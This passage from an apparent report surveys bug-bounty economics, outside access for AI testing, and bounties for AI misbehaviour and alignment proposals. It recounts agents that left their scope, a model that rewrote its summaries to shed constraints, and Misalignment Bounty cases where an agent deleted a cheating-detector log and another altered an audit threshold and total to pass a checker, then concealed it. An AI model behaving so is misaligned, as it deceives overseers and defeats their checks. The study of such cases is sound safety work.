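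Objections that fail the test should go on a separate list for someone to read, because every current proposal may share a fatal flaw. A second, shorter search could also attack only the assumptions that the first search accepted.

### Access for outside testers

Anyone may criticise a published proposal, but testing a trained model requires access to it. Fernhill's testers had signed permission. An outsider who probes a commercial AI model usually has only the company's terms of service, which may forbid the attempt.

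In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argued that rules meant to deter misuse also discourage honest testing, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They considered companies' own access programmes a poor substitute for independent research, partly because the company decides who gets in. They proposed that companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from being sued, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension.

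A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues added proposals for handling the flaws outsiders find. They called for standard report forms and rules of engagement, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for distributing reports, since a flaw in one company's model may affect others.

A safe harbour protects people who can already use a model, but doesn't open a closed one. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders could study it only by agreement. The terms that METR accepted show what such an agreement can involve:

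- Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, up from the two originally planned. They received about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.
- They had seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The scope left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had responded.
- They could not run the research model themselves.
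- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR could say whether anything important was missing.
- METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

METR says it stands by its conclusions, but was aware that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out.

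A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, called these terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, with laws to compel companies if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants later inquiries to trace misconduct to particular training runs and to examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

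Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would have all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. Investigators could then change the instructions and see whether the agents still left their scope, which METR couldn't do with OpenAI's research model.

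## How do bug bounties pay for valid reports?

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to everyone, whereas METR had to negotiate its access to OpenAI's transcripts. The company pays only for valid reports, so a researcher who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. The company still has to read the reports it doesn't pay for, and AI has made reports much easier to write than to check.

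### The rules of a bounty

Many companies run their bounties through HackerOne, a platform that receives reports and records each researcher's results. The code-hosting company GitHub (2026) is one of them, and the rules it restructured in July 2026 are a good example of how a bounty works.

A report first has to be eligible. GitHub publishes a list of findings it won't pay for, such as ways to discover which accounts exist. It also rejects attacks that work only if the victim chooses to trust the attacker's material, for example by copying a malicious code repository onto their computer.

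The reporter then has to demonstrate the flaw with a proof of concept that carries out the attack and shows what an attacker would gain. GitHub treats a report as incomplete if it only describes what a flaw could lead to.

If GitHub accepts the report, the payment depends on how severe the flaw is and on whether the researcher belongs to an invitation-only programme.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
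|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for an invitation, a researcher needs one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. HackerOne gives researchers a "signal" score based on their record, and an ineligible report can lower it. Researchers whose score is below GitHub's minimum, including newcomers, can make up to four initial submissions to demonstrate their skill.

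Bug bounty programs typically pay nothing for duplicate reports, as Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) note in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. If two people find the same flaw, the first to report it gets the whole reward.

Bug bounties usually also set terms on disclosure. The standard practice is for the researcher to give the developer time to fix the flaw before publishing the details (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*).

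### The reporter's choice

Suppose Fernhill, the imaginary pharmacy, offers a reward R for each valid report. A researcher suspects a flaw and thinks Fernhill will accept the report with probability p. Writing and sending it costs c, and an invalid report brings a penalty d. The researcher's expected gain is

pR − (1 − p)d − c

This is positive when

p > (c + d)/(R + d)

The time already spent on searching doesn't appear in the formula, because the researcher can't get it back either way.

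Suppose the bounty R is $1,000 and there is no penalty for invalid reports. If a careful write-up takes $100 worth of the researcher's time, reporting is profitable on average when p, the chance that the report is valid, is above 10%. If an AI writes the report for $1, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A finding with a 1 in 500 chance of being valid is then worth submitting, since it earns $2 on average and costs $1. Fernhill would receive about 500 such reports for each valid one, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take 250 hours. A $50 penalty for each invalid report would raise the threshold for AI-written reports to about 4.9%.

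Suppose a valid report saves Fernhill $5,000, of which it pays out $1,000, and checking any report costs $100. If p is the chance that a report is valid, the report is worth reading when p × $4,000 is more than $100, so Fernhill's threshold is 2.5%. When writing a report cost $100, researchers who followed the formula sent only reports worth reading. At $1, they also send reports with chances between 0.1% and 2.5%, which cost Fernhill more than they save. A penalty of about $25 would raise the researchers' threshold to match Fernhill's.

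The real gap between the cost of writing a report and the cost of checking it can be even larger. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and televisions. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents to produce each one. The example comes from a security vendor and assumes that somebody checks every finding by hand.

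### What each remedy does

The table shows how various remedies would change the threshold for an AI-written report that costs $1, starting from a reward of $1,000.

| Remedy | Example | Reporting pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.1% |
| Deposit | The reporter loses $50 if the report is invalid | 4.9% |
| Entry fee | The reporter pays $50 for every report | 5.1% |
| Reputation | An invalid report costs an established researcher $200 in future earnings | 16.8% |
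| Rate limit | The reporter has one submission left, and another finding with a 20% chance | 20% |
| Required proof | Building the proof costs another $20 | 2.1% |
| Smaller reward | Fernhill pays $250 | 0.4% |

A deposit and a fee have almost the same threshold, but a deposit is fairer to good reporters. Someone with a 90% chance of being right expects to lose $5 of a $50 deposit, but all of a $50 fee. But Fernhill would judge the reports and keep the lost deposits, which would give it a reason to reject reports. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) argues against charging reporters because international payments and refunds would create more work and a charge would keep out some people with genuine findings.

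A reputation system works only on researchers who have a reputation to lose. A newcomer who can open another account faces no penalty, so their threshold stays at 0.1%. Opening new accounts also gets around a rate limit, unless the platform can tell that they belong to the same person.

Requiring proof has benefits the table doesn't show. A researcher who has to run the attack learns whether it works before sending a report, so many worthless reports never reach Fernhill. A good proof also makes the remaining reports quicker to check. But building a proof, once a complicated part of the reporter's work, is now "just a prompt or two", as Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop*.

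Cutting the reward deters careful reporters more than careless ones. If it falls from $1,000 to $250, the chance of payment needed to break even rises from 0.1% to 0.4% for a report that costs $1 to produce, but from 10% to 40% for a careful report that costs $100. With no reward, no report pays for itself, so only people with another motive will send one.

The formula also assumes that researchers can judge their own chances. Someone who believes an AI's confident but false report may estimate p at 90%, and none of these remedies would stop their first attempt. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people whose reports he rejected.

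### The end of curl's bounty

The curl project ran its bug bounty program from April 2019 to 31 January 2026. It confirmed 87 vulnerabilities, and researchers received over $100,000, an average of more than $1,100 per vulnerability. A separate organisation, the Internet Bug Bounty, funded the rewards, so the program mainly took up curl maintainers' time.

In earlier years, more than 15% of reports to one open source project described real vulnerabilities. The share fell below 5% in 2025, as made-up AI-written reports became more common and even the more plausible reports got worse. In January 2026, the project received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

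This is roughly what the formula predicts. A report with a 5% chance of earning about $1,150 brings in $57 on average, which is a good return if the report costs a dollar to produce but a poor one for a day's work.

Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because the open-source projects Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties through HackerOne, and their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year. Stenberg doesn't know why curl was affected more, but he found that HackerOne's reputation system and other settings weren't enough to protect it.

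Stenberg therefore ended the rewards and moved curl off HackerOne. The project returned in March because GitHub's reporting tool hadn't been good enough, and by then the reports had changed. In *High-Quality Chaos*, published in April, Stenberg (2026) wrote that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

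Stenberg attributes the better quality mostly to better AI tools rather than to the end of the rewards. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he says that HackerOne had changed nothing that could explain it, and that many projects on other platforms saw the same improvement. The continuing flood of reports shows that many people will report flaws in curl without a reward from the project. Maillart and colleagues describe reputation as an important motive for researchers, and a published vulnerability in such a widely used program helps a researcher's reputation.

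Better reports haven't made triage easier. Maintainers can close a false report once somebody has disproved it, but for a valid one they must confirm the flaw, decide how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and draft a public notice. Stenberg says this takes hours to days, and longer for high-quality reports.

### Real bugs that don't qualify

Most of the flaws that AI now finds in curl are real, but few of them are vulnerabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities. The maintainers' verdicts appear in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by Stenberg (2026):

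- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the scanner's findings, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. About 43% of ordinary reports to curl earlier in 2026 described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The comparison is slightly biased against the scanner because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

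The prospect of a bounty doesn't explain the scanner's exaggeration, because it couldn't earn one. Stenberg says AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as human reporters often are. Many of the flaws the tools find occur only with an odd combination of options that no real application would use.

In the formula, p is the chance that the company accepts the report, which can be much lower than the chance that the bug exists. Requiring proof doesn't eliminate this difference. For example, the scanner's findings came with programs that reproduced the problems, but a maintainer still had to decide whether each one could harm anyone.

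Curl has also changed its disclosure terms to cope with the number of reports. Since 26 October 2026, reporters have had to report suspected low- or medium-severity flaws publicly, and only more serious ones stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. He hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

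### GitHub and OpenAI change their prices

GitHub had the same trouble with weak reports but kept its bounty. Before the July restructuring, it had begun requiring a working proof of concept for every report and sending company merchandise instead of money for findings with little effect on security. With the new price list, it then moved money from the public programme to researchers with a good record.

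The low public rewards probably do little to stop AI-written reports, since a report that costs $1 to produce breaks even on a $250 reward if it has a 0.4% chance of being accepted. The limit on submissions should do more. Skilled researchers also have a reason to protect their reputations, because those who are invited earn $5,500 more for each medium-severity finding. But GitHub announced these rules before they took effect, so we can't tell from the announcement whether they worked.

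OpenAI, by contrast, raised its payments for security flaws in November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

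A larger reward attracts better researchers but also makes weaker reports worth sending. If the reward is $30,000 and a report costs $1 to submit, a researcher breaks even with a one in 30,000 chance of earning the reward. Even with a $50 penalty, the break-even chance is only about 0.17%. OpenAI's bonuses should help, because they go to high-quality reports and to researchers in the higher tiers of a loyalty scheme. A report with a reliable proof of concept therefore earns more than a vague one about the same flaw.

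OpenAI's engineers also use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If that makes reports less work to check, OpenAI can handle more bad ones than a small project like curl can.

### Why newcomers matter

A reward also has to keep people searching after they have found the easy flaws. Maillart and colleagues studied payments in 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016. Most programmes received a burst of valid reports within weeks of opening. The weekly number then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme would get about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. A few programmes didn't follow this pattern, including Twitter's, where the rate stayed almost constant.

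Each researcher also runs out of bugs to find within a programme. Maillart and colleagues calculated an expected payoff by multiplying how often researchers found their k-th bug by how much they had earned by then.

| | Chance of reaching the k-th find | Total reward by then | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one programme | k^−1.85 | k^1.40 | k^−0.45 |
| Across all programmes | k^−1.05 | k^1.24 | k^0.19 |

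Within one programme, doubling k lowers the expected payoff by about 27%, because later finds become rarer faster than their rewards grow. Across all programmes, doubling k raises it by about 14%. A researcher who has found a few bugs in one product therefore does better by moving to another, and many seem to do so, judging by the records. In the simplest of four statistical models, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. These payoffs leave out the researchers' own costs, which aren't in the public records.

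The number of bugs found also rose with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Part of this may be because products with more flaws attract more researchers. Still, Maillart and colleagues take it as support for an older theory that each tester's different mix of skills and habits exposes flaws that others miss.

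They advise putting effort into recruiting newcomers rather than keeping researchers who have already done well. GitHub's invitation-only programme does nearly the opposite. The advice is based on data from before the flood of AI-written reports, when a stranger's report was more likely to represent real work, so GitHub may be right to be more selective now. Its limit of four initial submissions is a reasonable compromise, because it still lets a newcomer report an unusual idea while holding someone with a thousand AI-written reports to four.

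Maillart and colleagues also suggest raising rewards when a product has a major update, since people who have exhausted the old code can then search the new code. OpenAI's scheme similarly has separate bonus funds for testing newly launched features. Maillart and colleagues also suggest cutting rewards when a program is overloaded with reports, but this looks worse today because it would discourage careful reporters more than people who send AI-written reports.

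An older proposal, by Ozment, is to start with a low reward and raise it steadily until somebody reports a flaw. Researchers could wait for a higher reward as flaws became harder to find, but they would risk losing all of it to someone else.

### How often two people find the same bug

That risk depends on how often two people find the same flaw. Atefi and colleagues measured this with reports on the web browsers Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome). They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a different person also reported it. The table separates stable releases, which ordinary users have, from development releases, which mainly testers use.

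| | Flaws rediscovered | Average time to repair | Outside reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.63% | 81 days | 1,297 |
| Chromium, development | 4.26% | 12 days | 198 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.27% | 74 days | 413 |
| Firefox, development | 12.37% | 103 days | 285 |

The rates depend on how many people are looking and how long they have. Flaws in Chromium's development releases have the lowest rate, but they also had the fewest outside reporters and were fixed fastest. Taking this into account, Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in development releases are easier to find. Earlier studies with much smaller samples found rates of 7.69% in Microsoft's security bulletins and about 4.6% in the browsers.

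Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report, then continued at a low rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find and that others may stay hidden for years. A report is worth more if others are likely to find the same flaw, since repairing a flaw that nobody else would ever find protects no one. The measured rediscovery rates are too high to dismiss bounties as a poor investment on these grounds.

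Outside researchers also found different kinds of flaws than the companies' own staff did. In Chromium, the most common flaw in internal reports was reading or writing outside a permitted area of memory, while the most common in outside reports was using a pointer to memory that the program had already released. A bounty can therefore bring in reports of flaws that more work by the same staff might miss.

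These browser reports end in September 2022, before the surge in AI-assisted reports. Duplicates have probably become more common since then, because many people now run similar tools on the same code. Stenberg gets very detailed duplicates, and Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, has seen people report the same flaw on several days in a row.

Duplicates reduce p for everyone. Suppose ten people use the same AI tool and find the same real flaw in Fernhill's website on the same day. Each has about a 10% chance of being first. If a report costs $1, all ten will send one, and Fernhill has to read ten reports to learn about one flaw. A researcher whose careful write-up costs $100 would only break even and may look for flaws elsewhere.

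Frequent rediscovery also weakens the case for secrecy. Tarreau argues that keeping a flaw private while developers fix it is pointless if anyone with a widely available tool could find and publish it the next day.

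## Can a bounty find flaws in AI behaviour or in a written argument?

Software bounties usually pay for a failure that the company can replay. Four programmes have offered money for failures that are harder to pin down. They are listed here by their distance from ordinary software:

- OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March 2026, pays for harmful behaviour in the company's products.
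- The Misalignment Bounty, run by the AI safety group Palisade Research, paid for examples of AI agents pursuing goals that nobody intended. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignment Bounty*, report the results.
- Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2), a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, paid people for showing that a language model's documentation was wrong. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, describe it from the judges' side.
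- The Alignment Research Center's contest of early 2022 paid for written proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem that the diamond vault illustrates.

| Programme | Reports or entries | Awards | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Bug Bounty, to June 2026 | unknown | 6 | unknown |
| Misalignment Bounty | 295 | 9 | $3,750 |
| GRT2 | 200 | more than 20 | $7,400 |
| ELK contest | 197 | 56 | $274,000 |

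### Harmful behaviour in a product

OpenAI used to exclude this kind of report from its security bounty. In the November 2025 rules, it told researchers that model safety issues don't suit a bounty because they aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. It asked people to send such issues through a feedback form, without payment.

The Safety Bug Bounty avoids this difficulty by accepting mainly issues that resemble bugs. It covers agents that a stranger's text can hijack, agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information, and ways of evading account restrictions. Other harmful actions by an agent count if the harm is plausible and material. General jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) don't count, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for particular kinds. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams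 judge the reports.

A valid report must also describe a problem that OpenAI can address through clear steps. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying that it pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A report about the human simulator would fail this rule, because the human simulator isn't a flaw in a particular product and nobody knows how to fix it.

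OpenAI's announcement requires the harmful behaviour to recur in at least half of attempts, but only for hijacked agents. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique from June 2026, treats this as the rule for every report and calls it far too strict, since a terrorist needs a jailbreak to work only once. The critique also quotes a more flexible general rule, under which OpenAI may accept a less reliable attack if the result is serious and the researcher can show that it wasn't a fluke.

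The objection to the number itself is reasonable, because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, which a program can easily make. But a 50% rule makes reports much easier to check. An engineer who replays an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work if it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the engineer needs about 300 replays to be nearly as sure. OpenAI could instead accept any success rate, require the logs behind it, and base the reward on the harm that repeated attempts could do.

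The programme has paid out very little. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported two rewards, averaging $500, a few days after the launch. The June critique counted six rewards in total, with an average of $250 over the latest three months. Both averages could be right if the first two rewards came before those three months. By comparison, OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or about twelve a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

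The critique also dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI's announcement. A private trial before the public launch would explain the earlier date and the two rewards within days, but the announcement mentions no trial.

The critique suggests several reasons for the low count. Its author thinks the most likely is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust. Alternatively, too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may define valid reports narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected and why. The rewards are also small by the company's own standards. The maximum at launch was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, while OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for a security flaw, including bonuses, according to Pogorelec.

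Even a generous bounty would miss misbehaviour that happens before release. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One concerned an unreleased model that rewrote its own working summaries so as to disregard its normal constraints. Outsiders had no access to that model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any OpenAI employee can now flag such behaviour and ask for a public report, though technical staff decide whether to publish one.

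### A persuasive example of misalignment

Palisade wanted examples that would make people take AI risks more seriously, so its eight criteria covered audience appeal as well as evidence. The behaviour had to be within the abilities of current or near-future AI, do real harm and arise without a contrived prompt. The story also had to be novel, easy to explain in two or three sentences, and likely to spread. A dull but serious failure could therefore lose to a vivid one, so the nine awards don't show how many of the 295 submissions contained real misalignment.

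The bounty handled replay well because each entrant supplied a prompt, a description and an isolated computing environment in which Palisade could run an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model. Palisade used a language model to look for misalignment in the logs, and people then analysed the examples and chose the winners. In fuzzing terms, the entrants built the harness, and the language model and the people served as the test oracle.

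The $1,000 first prize went to a puzzle that the agent had to solve by hand. The agent instead wrote a program to generate the moves. When the game's cheating detector recorded the violation in a file, the agent tried to delete the file.

A $500 winner was harder to judge. The entrant asked the agent to audit a list of transactions and get a checking program to approve the result. The checker wanted five to seven suspicious transactions, but the audit reported none, partly because its counting script had a genuine bug. The agent then:

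1. lowered the threshold for a suspicious sum from 10,000 to 1,000
2. changed the total in the report from 0 to 5 by hand, which satisfied the checker
3. repaired the counting script, but left the lower threshold in place
4. didn't mention the threshold when questioned afterwards.

Only two of the five flagged transactions seem to meet the original definition, so an agent that only repaired the script would probably have failed the check. The agent should still have reported the problem, so the award is defensible. But the example shows what this agent did when honest work couldn't pass, which is weak evidence of how often it would cheat in an ordinary audit.

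Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could keep refining a submission until it met the criteria, and that this differs from finding misbehaviour in ordinary use. They didn't test variations of the prompts, but they published the submissions so that others could.

### A false claim in a model card

The target at DEF CON was a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers wrote a deliberately ambitious one for OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A separate model, WildGuard, filtered harmful requests. Over two days, 495 participants looked for evidence that the card was wrong or incomplete.

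The judges came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. They asked whether a problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. To win the main award, a participant had to show that the card needed changing.

Hackers who were used to software bounties mostly submitted single prompts that produced a bad answer. One working attack proves a flaw in software, but one bad answer doesn't contradict a card's claim such as "the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups". AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 guesses to find a failure.

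After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that produced behaviour contrary to the card. They re-judged the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then barred jailbreaks from the lower tier, because participants could mass-produce them and collect $50 for each. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it showed that the card was wrong.

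McGregor and colleagues defend the small awards because these kept participants interested while they learned to build a statistical case. One security engineer began by submitting single prompts and objected when the judges rejected them. He then earned some $50 awards, moved on to systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total. The judges advise rewarding a few early finds but limiting how many people can claim them.

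A participant writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how he won the prize for the best single submission. He noticed that the card didn't cover legal advice, so he asked the model to summarise laws that didn't exist, and it invented summaries. His first report had eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20. After he supplied them, the organisers added a warning that the model may accidentally give professional advice and can't replace a qualified person.

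The CSET account also raises a problem with statistical claims. If a model refuses 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people, should the card change? Suppose a tester asks 200 questions about left-handed people and the model answers 20. If the true refusal rate were 95%, the tester would expect ten answers, and the chance of 20 or more would be about 0.3%. But if an AI breaker ran the same test on 400 groups, about one would look this bad by luck, so it should repeat the test with new questions before it reports anything.

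GRT2's software recorded every prompt and answer, which made it harder for participants to leave out failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

Checking the reports took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review, and they rejected most at the first stage as insignificant. They also discovered during the contest that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Some reports therefore reflected the contest's set-up more than either model.

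### A proposal that needs a new objection

The Alignment Research Center's contest paid builders, who proposed solutions, while its own researchers judged the proposals and acted as breakers, who looked for counterexamples. A builder could win at least $5,000 without solving the problem if the proposal survived every counterexample already on the center's public list. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that the researchers hadn't considered and that either was promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

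The list of known objections worked as a duplicate rule, because a proposal failed if one of them defeated it, however original its wording. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Alignment Research Center's rules sent in two rough proposals, and the organisers thought existing counterexamples covered both. An entrant who disagreed with an objection could argue that the situation it described was impossible.

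The list also grew during the contest. If several people sent similar ideas, the organisers could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to address. This saved the judges from answering the same idea repeatedly, but a proposal that would have won in January could fail in February. The organisers promised each person only the prize their best entry earned, so sending many variations brought little benefit. This rule would be useful now that AI can write variations with little effort.

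The Alignment Research Center announced that it had received 197 proposals "in total" in January and February, and that it was awarding 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, worth $274,000 altogether. This almost certainly includes the $70,000 awarded from 30 proposals in its earlier post, *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The Alignment Forum copy of that post specifies that the 30 proposals had arrived before 14 January and that the judges were still considering later ones.

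Nobody won $50,000. A proposal could win a prize just because the judges thought it required a new counterexample, so the 32 prizes aren't evidence that 32 proposals were sound.

### Prizes for criticism

A contest for finding flaws would reverse these rules and pay for new counterexamples. ERROR, a programme that pays reviewers for errors they find in published papers, is closer to this than the ELK contest was. Its reviewers can often recalculate a result from a paper's data, a firmer test than most alignment proposals allow.

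A sponsor can avoid having to define a valid report by offering a prize for the best criticism. *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) describes a $10,000 prize of this kind for Twofish, an encryption method that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had helped to design. The winning criticism didn't have to break Twofish completely, and the judges only had to decide which one was best. The drawback is that the sponsor may have to pay for a minor complaint if nobody finds anything serious.

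For an alignment proposal, a sponsor could borrow GRT2's standard and accept an objection if answering it requires a change to the proposal's text. The change could be a repaired step or a new assumption, such as "no plan tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect". Someone other than the builder should decide whether a change is needed, because builders have an incentive to say that their text already covers the problem. The published result should also include any new assumption, since a builder can answer many objections just by assuming that the problem won't occur.

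### The unclaimed bounty

Suppose the developers of a vault proposal offer $10,000 for a fatal objection and double the prize every three months. After two years the prize has reached $2.56 million, and nobody has claimed it. The developers might present this as evidence that the proposal works. Sponsors sometimes raise prizes. For example, OpenAI (2026) doubled the main reward in its private bounty on biological risks to $50,000 in July.

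Schneier argued in 1998 that a contest without a winner shows only that nobody won. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the encryption method FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person who recovered the text. Nobody did, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by other methods. Contestants had been given very little information and could win only by recovering the text.

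He also objected that a sponsor doesn't know who took part. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may all try the same thing, or may not be competent. The prize is often too small, and at his figure of $125 an hour, $10,000 paid for only two weeks of work. The rules can also exclude more serious attacks. If the prize is for stealing a book from Schneier's house, a burglar who forges the deeds to the house wins nothing, though the loss is far greater. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, adds that someone who finds a flaw may keep quiet and use it once the product ships.

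How much the missing claim should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the contest was to expose a flaw. Let q be the chance, before the contest, that the proposal has a fatal flaw. Let a be the chance that the contest would produce a valid report if the flaw existed. If nobody claims the prize, the chance of a flaw becomes

q(1 − a) / (q(1 − a) + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 90%, which seems fair for a field where most proposals fail. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that someone capable makes a serious attempt, a 50% chance that they then find the flaw, a 90% chance that they report it and an 80% chance that the judges accept it. Multiplying these four chances gives a = 14.4%.

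| Contest | a | Chance of a flaw if nobody claims |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.4% | 88.5% |
| The prize is large enough that someone able certainly tries | 36% | 85.2% |
| A contest that would expose nearly any fatal flaw | 95% | 31.0% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why raising the prize has a limited effect. A larger prize attracts more effort, but it doesn't make the flaw easier to recognise or the judges more reliable. Schneier goes slightly too far in saying that an unclaimed prize proves nothing, because it is weak evidence whenever a is above zero. He is right that we can't judge the strength of that evidence from the size of the prize.

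People might also wait for the prize to rise, as in Ozment's proposal for software bounties. If the prize doubles every three months, a breaker who has found the flaw gains on average by waiting, unless the chance that someone else claims first is at least half. That chance is lowest for a subtle flaw that few others could find, so the rising prize may delay reports of the flaws that the developers most need to hear about.

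Schneier makes an exception for the contests run by the company RSA, which included factoring large numbers. He considered them fair and useful because researchers already wanted to work on the problem. The prize drew attention to work they would have done anyway.

### Evidence that able people tried

A sponsor can at least make an unclaimed prize much more informative by publishing how many people took part and how well they did. ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, offers money for AI systems that solve reasoning puzzles. It reported that its 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, with a best score of 24% and the grand prize still unclaimed.

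But a prize's terms can keep good teams away. After the 2024 contest, ARC Prize acknowledged that its requirement to publish winning work didn't suit well-funded start-ups, and that the team MindsAI had chosen not to share its work. So when a prize goes unclaimed, somebody outside the contest may still have done better than the entrants.

For an alignment proposal, readers would need to know several things before they gave much weight to a search that found nothing:

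- who searched, and whether they had found serious flaws in comparable proposals
- how many hours they spent, and which objections they tried and abandoned
- whether they worked separately and began from different ideas
- whether they had the full text and could ask the builder questions
- who judged the objections, and why the judges rejected each one
- whether the searchers were free to publish, including objections that the judges rejected.

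An open bounty leaves little record of unsuccessful searches, because people who find nothing usually don't write in. The sponsor could instead pay experts for their time. At Schneier's 1998 rate, five experts working two weeks each would cost $50,000, and the sponsor would have about 400 hours of recorded work even if they found no flaws. A bonus for each valid objection would give the experts a reason to keep looking. The sponsor could then run an open bounty to reach people it hadn't thought of.

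Paying everyone for unsuccessful searches would be unwise, since the $50 awards at GRT2 quickly attracted reports that people could mass-produce. A sponsor could limit these payments to people chosen for their track record and still pay anyone who found a real flaw.

AI breakers make part of this easier, because software can record every objection they try and how much computing they use. But a log of 10,000 attempts could come from a model that can't find the flaw, so the sponsor would also need to know how good the model is at finding such flaws.

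## How well do AI systems find flaws in code and in arguments?

By 2026, AI systems had found thousands of real flaws in software. There is much less evidence on how well they find flaws in written arguments, and it suggests they do worse. In 2025, the charity evaluator GiveWell asked AI models to criticise its research, and its staff set aside about 85% of the criticisms (*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2025).

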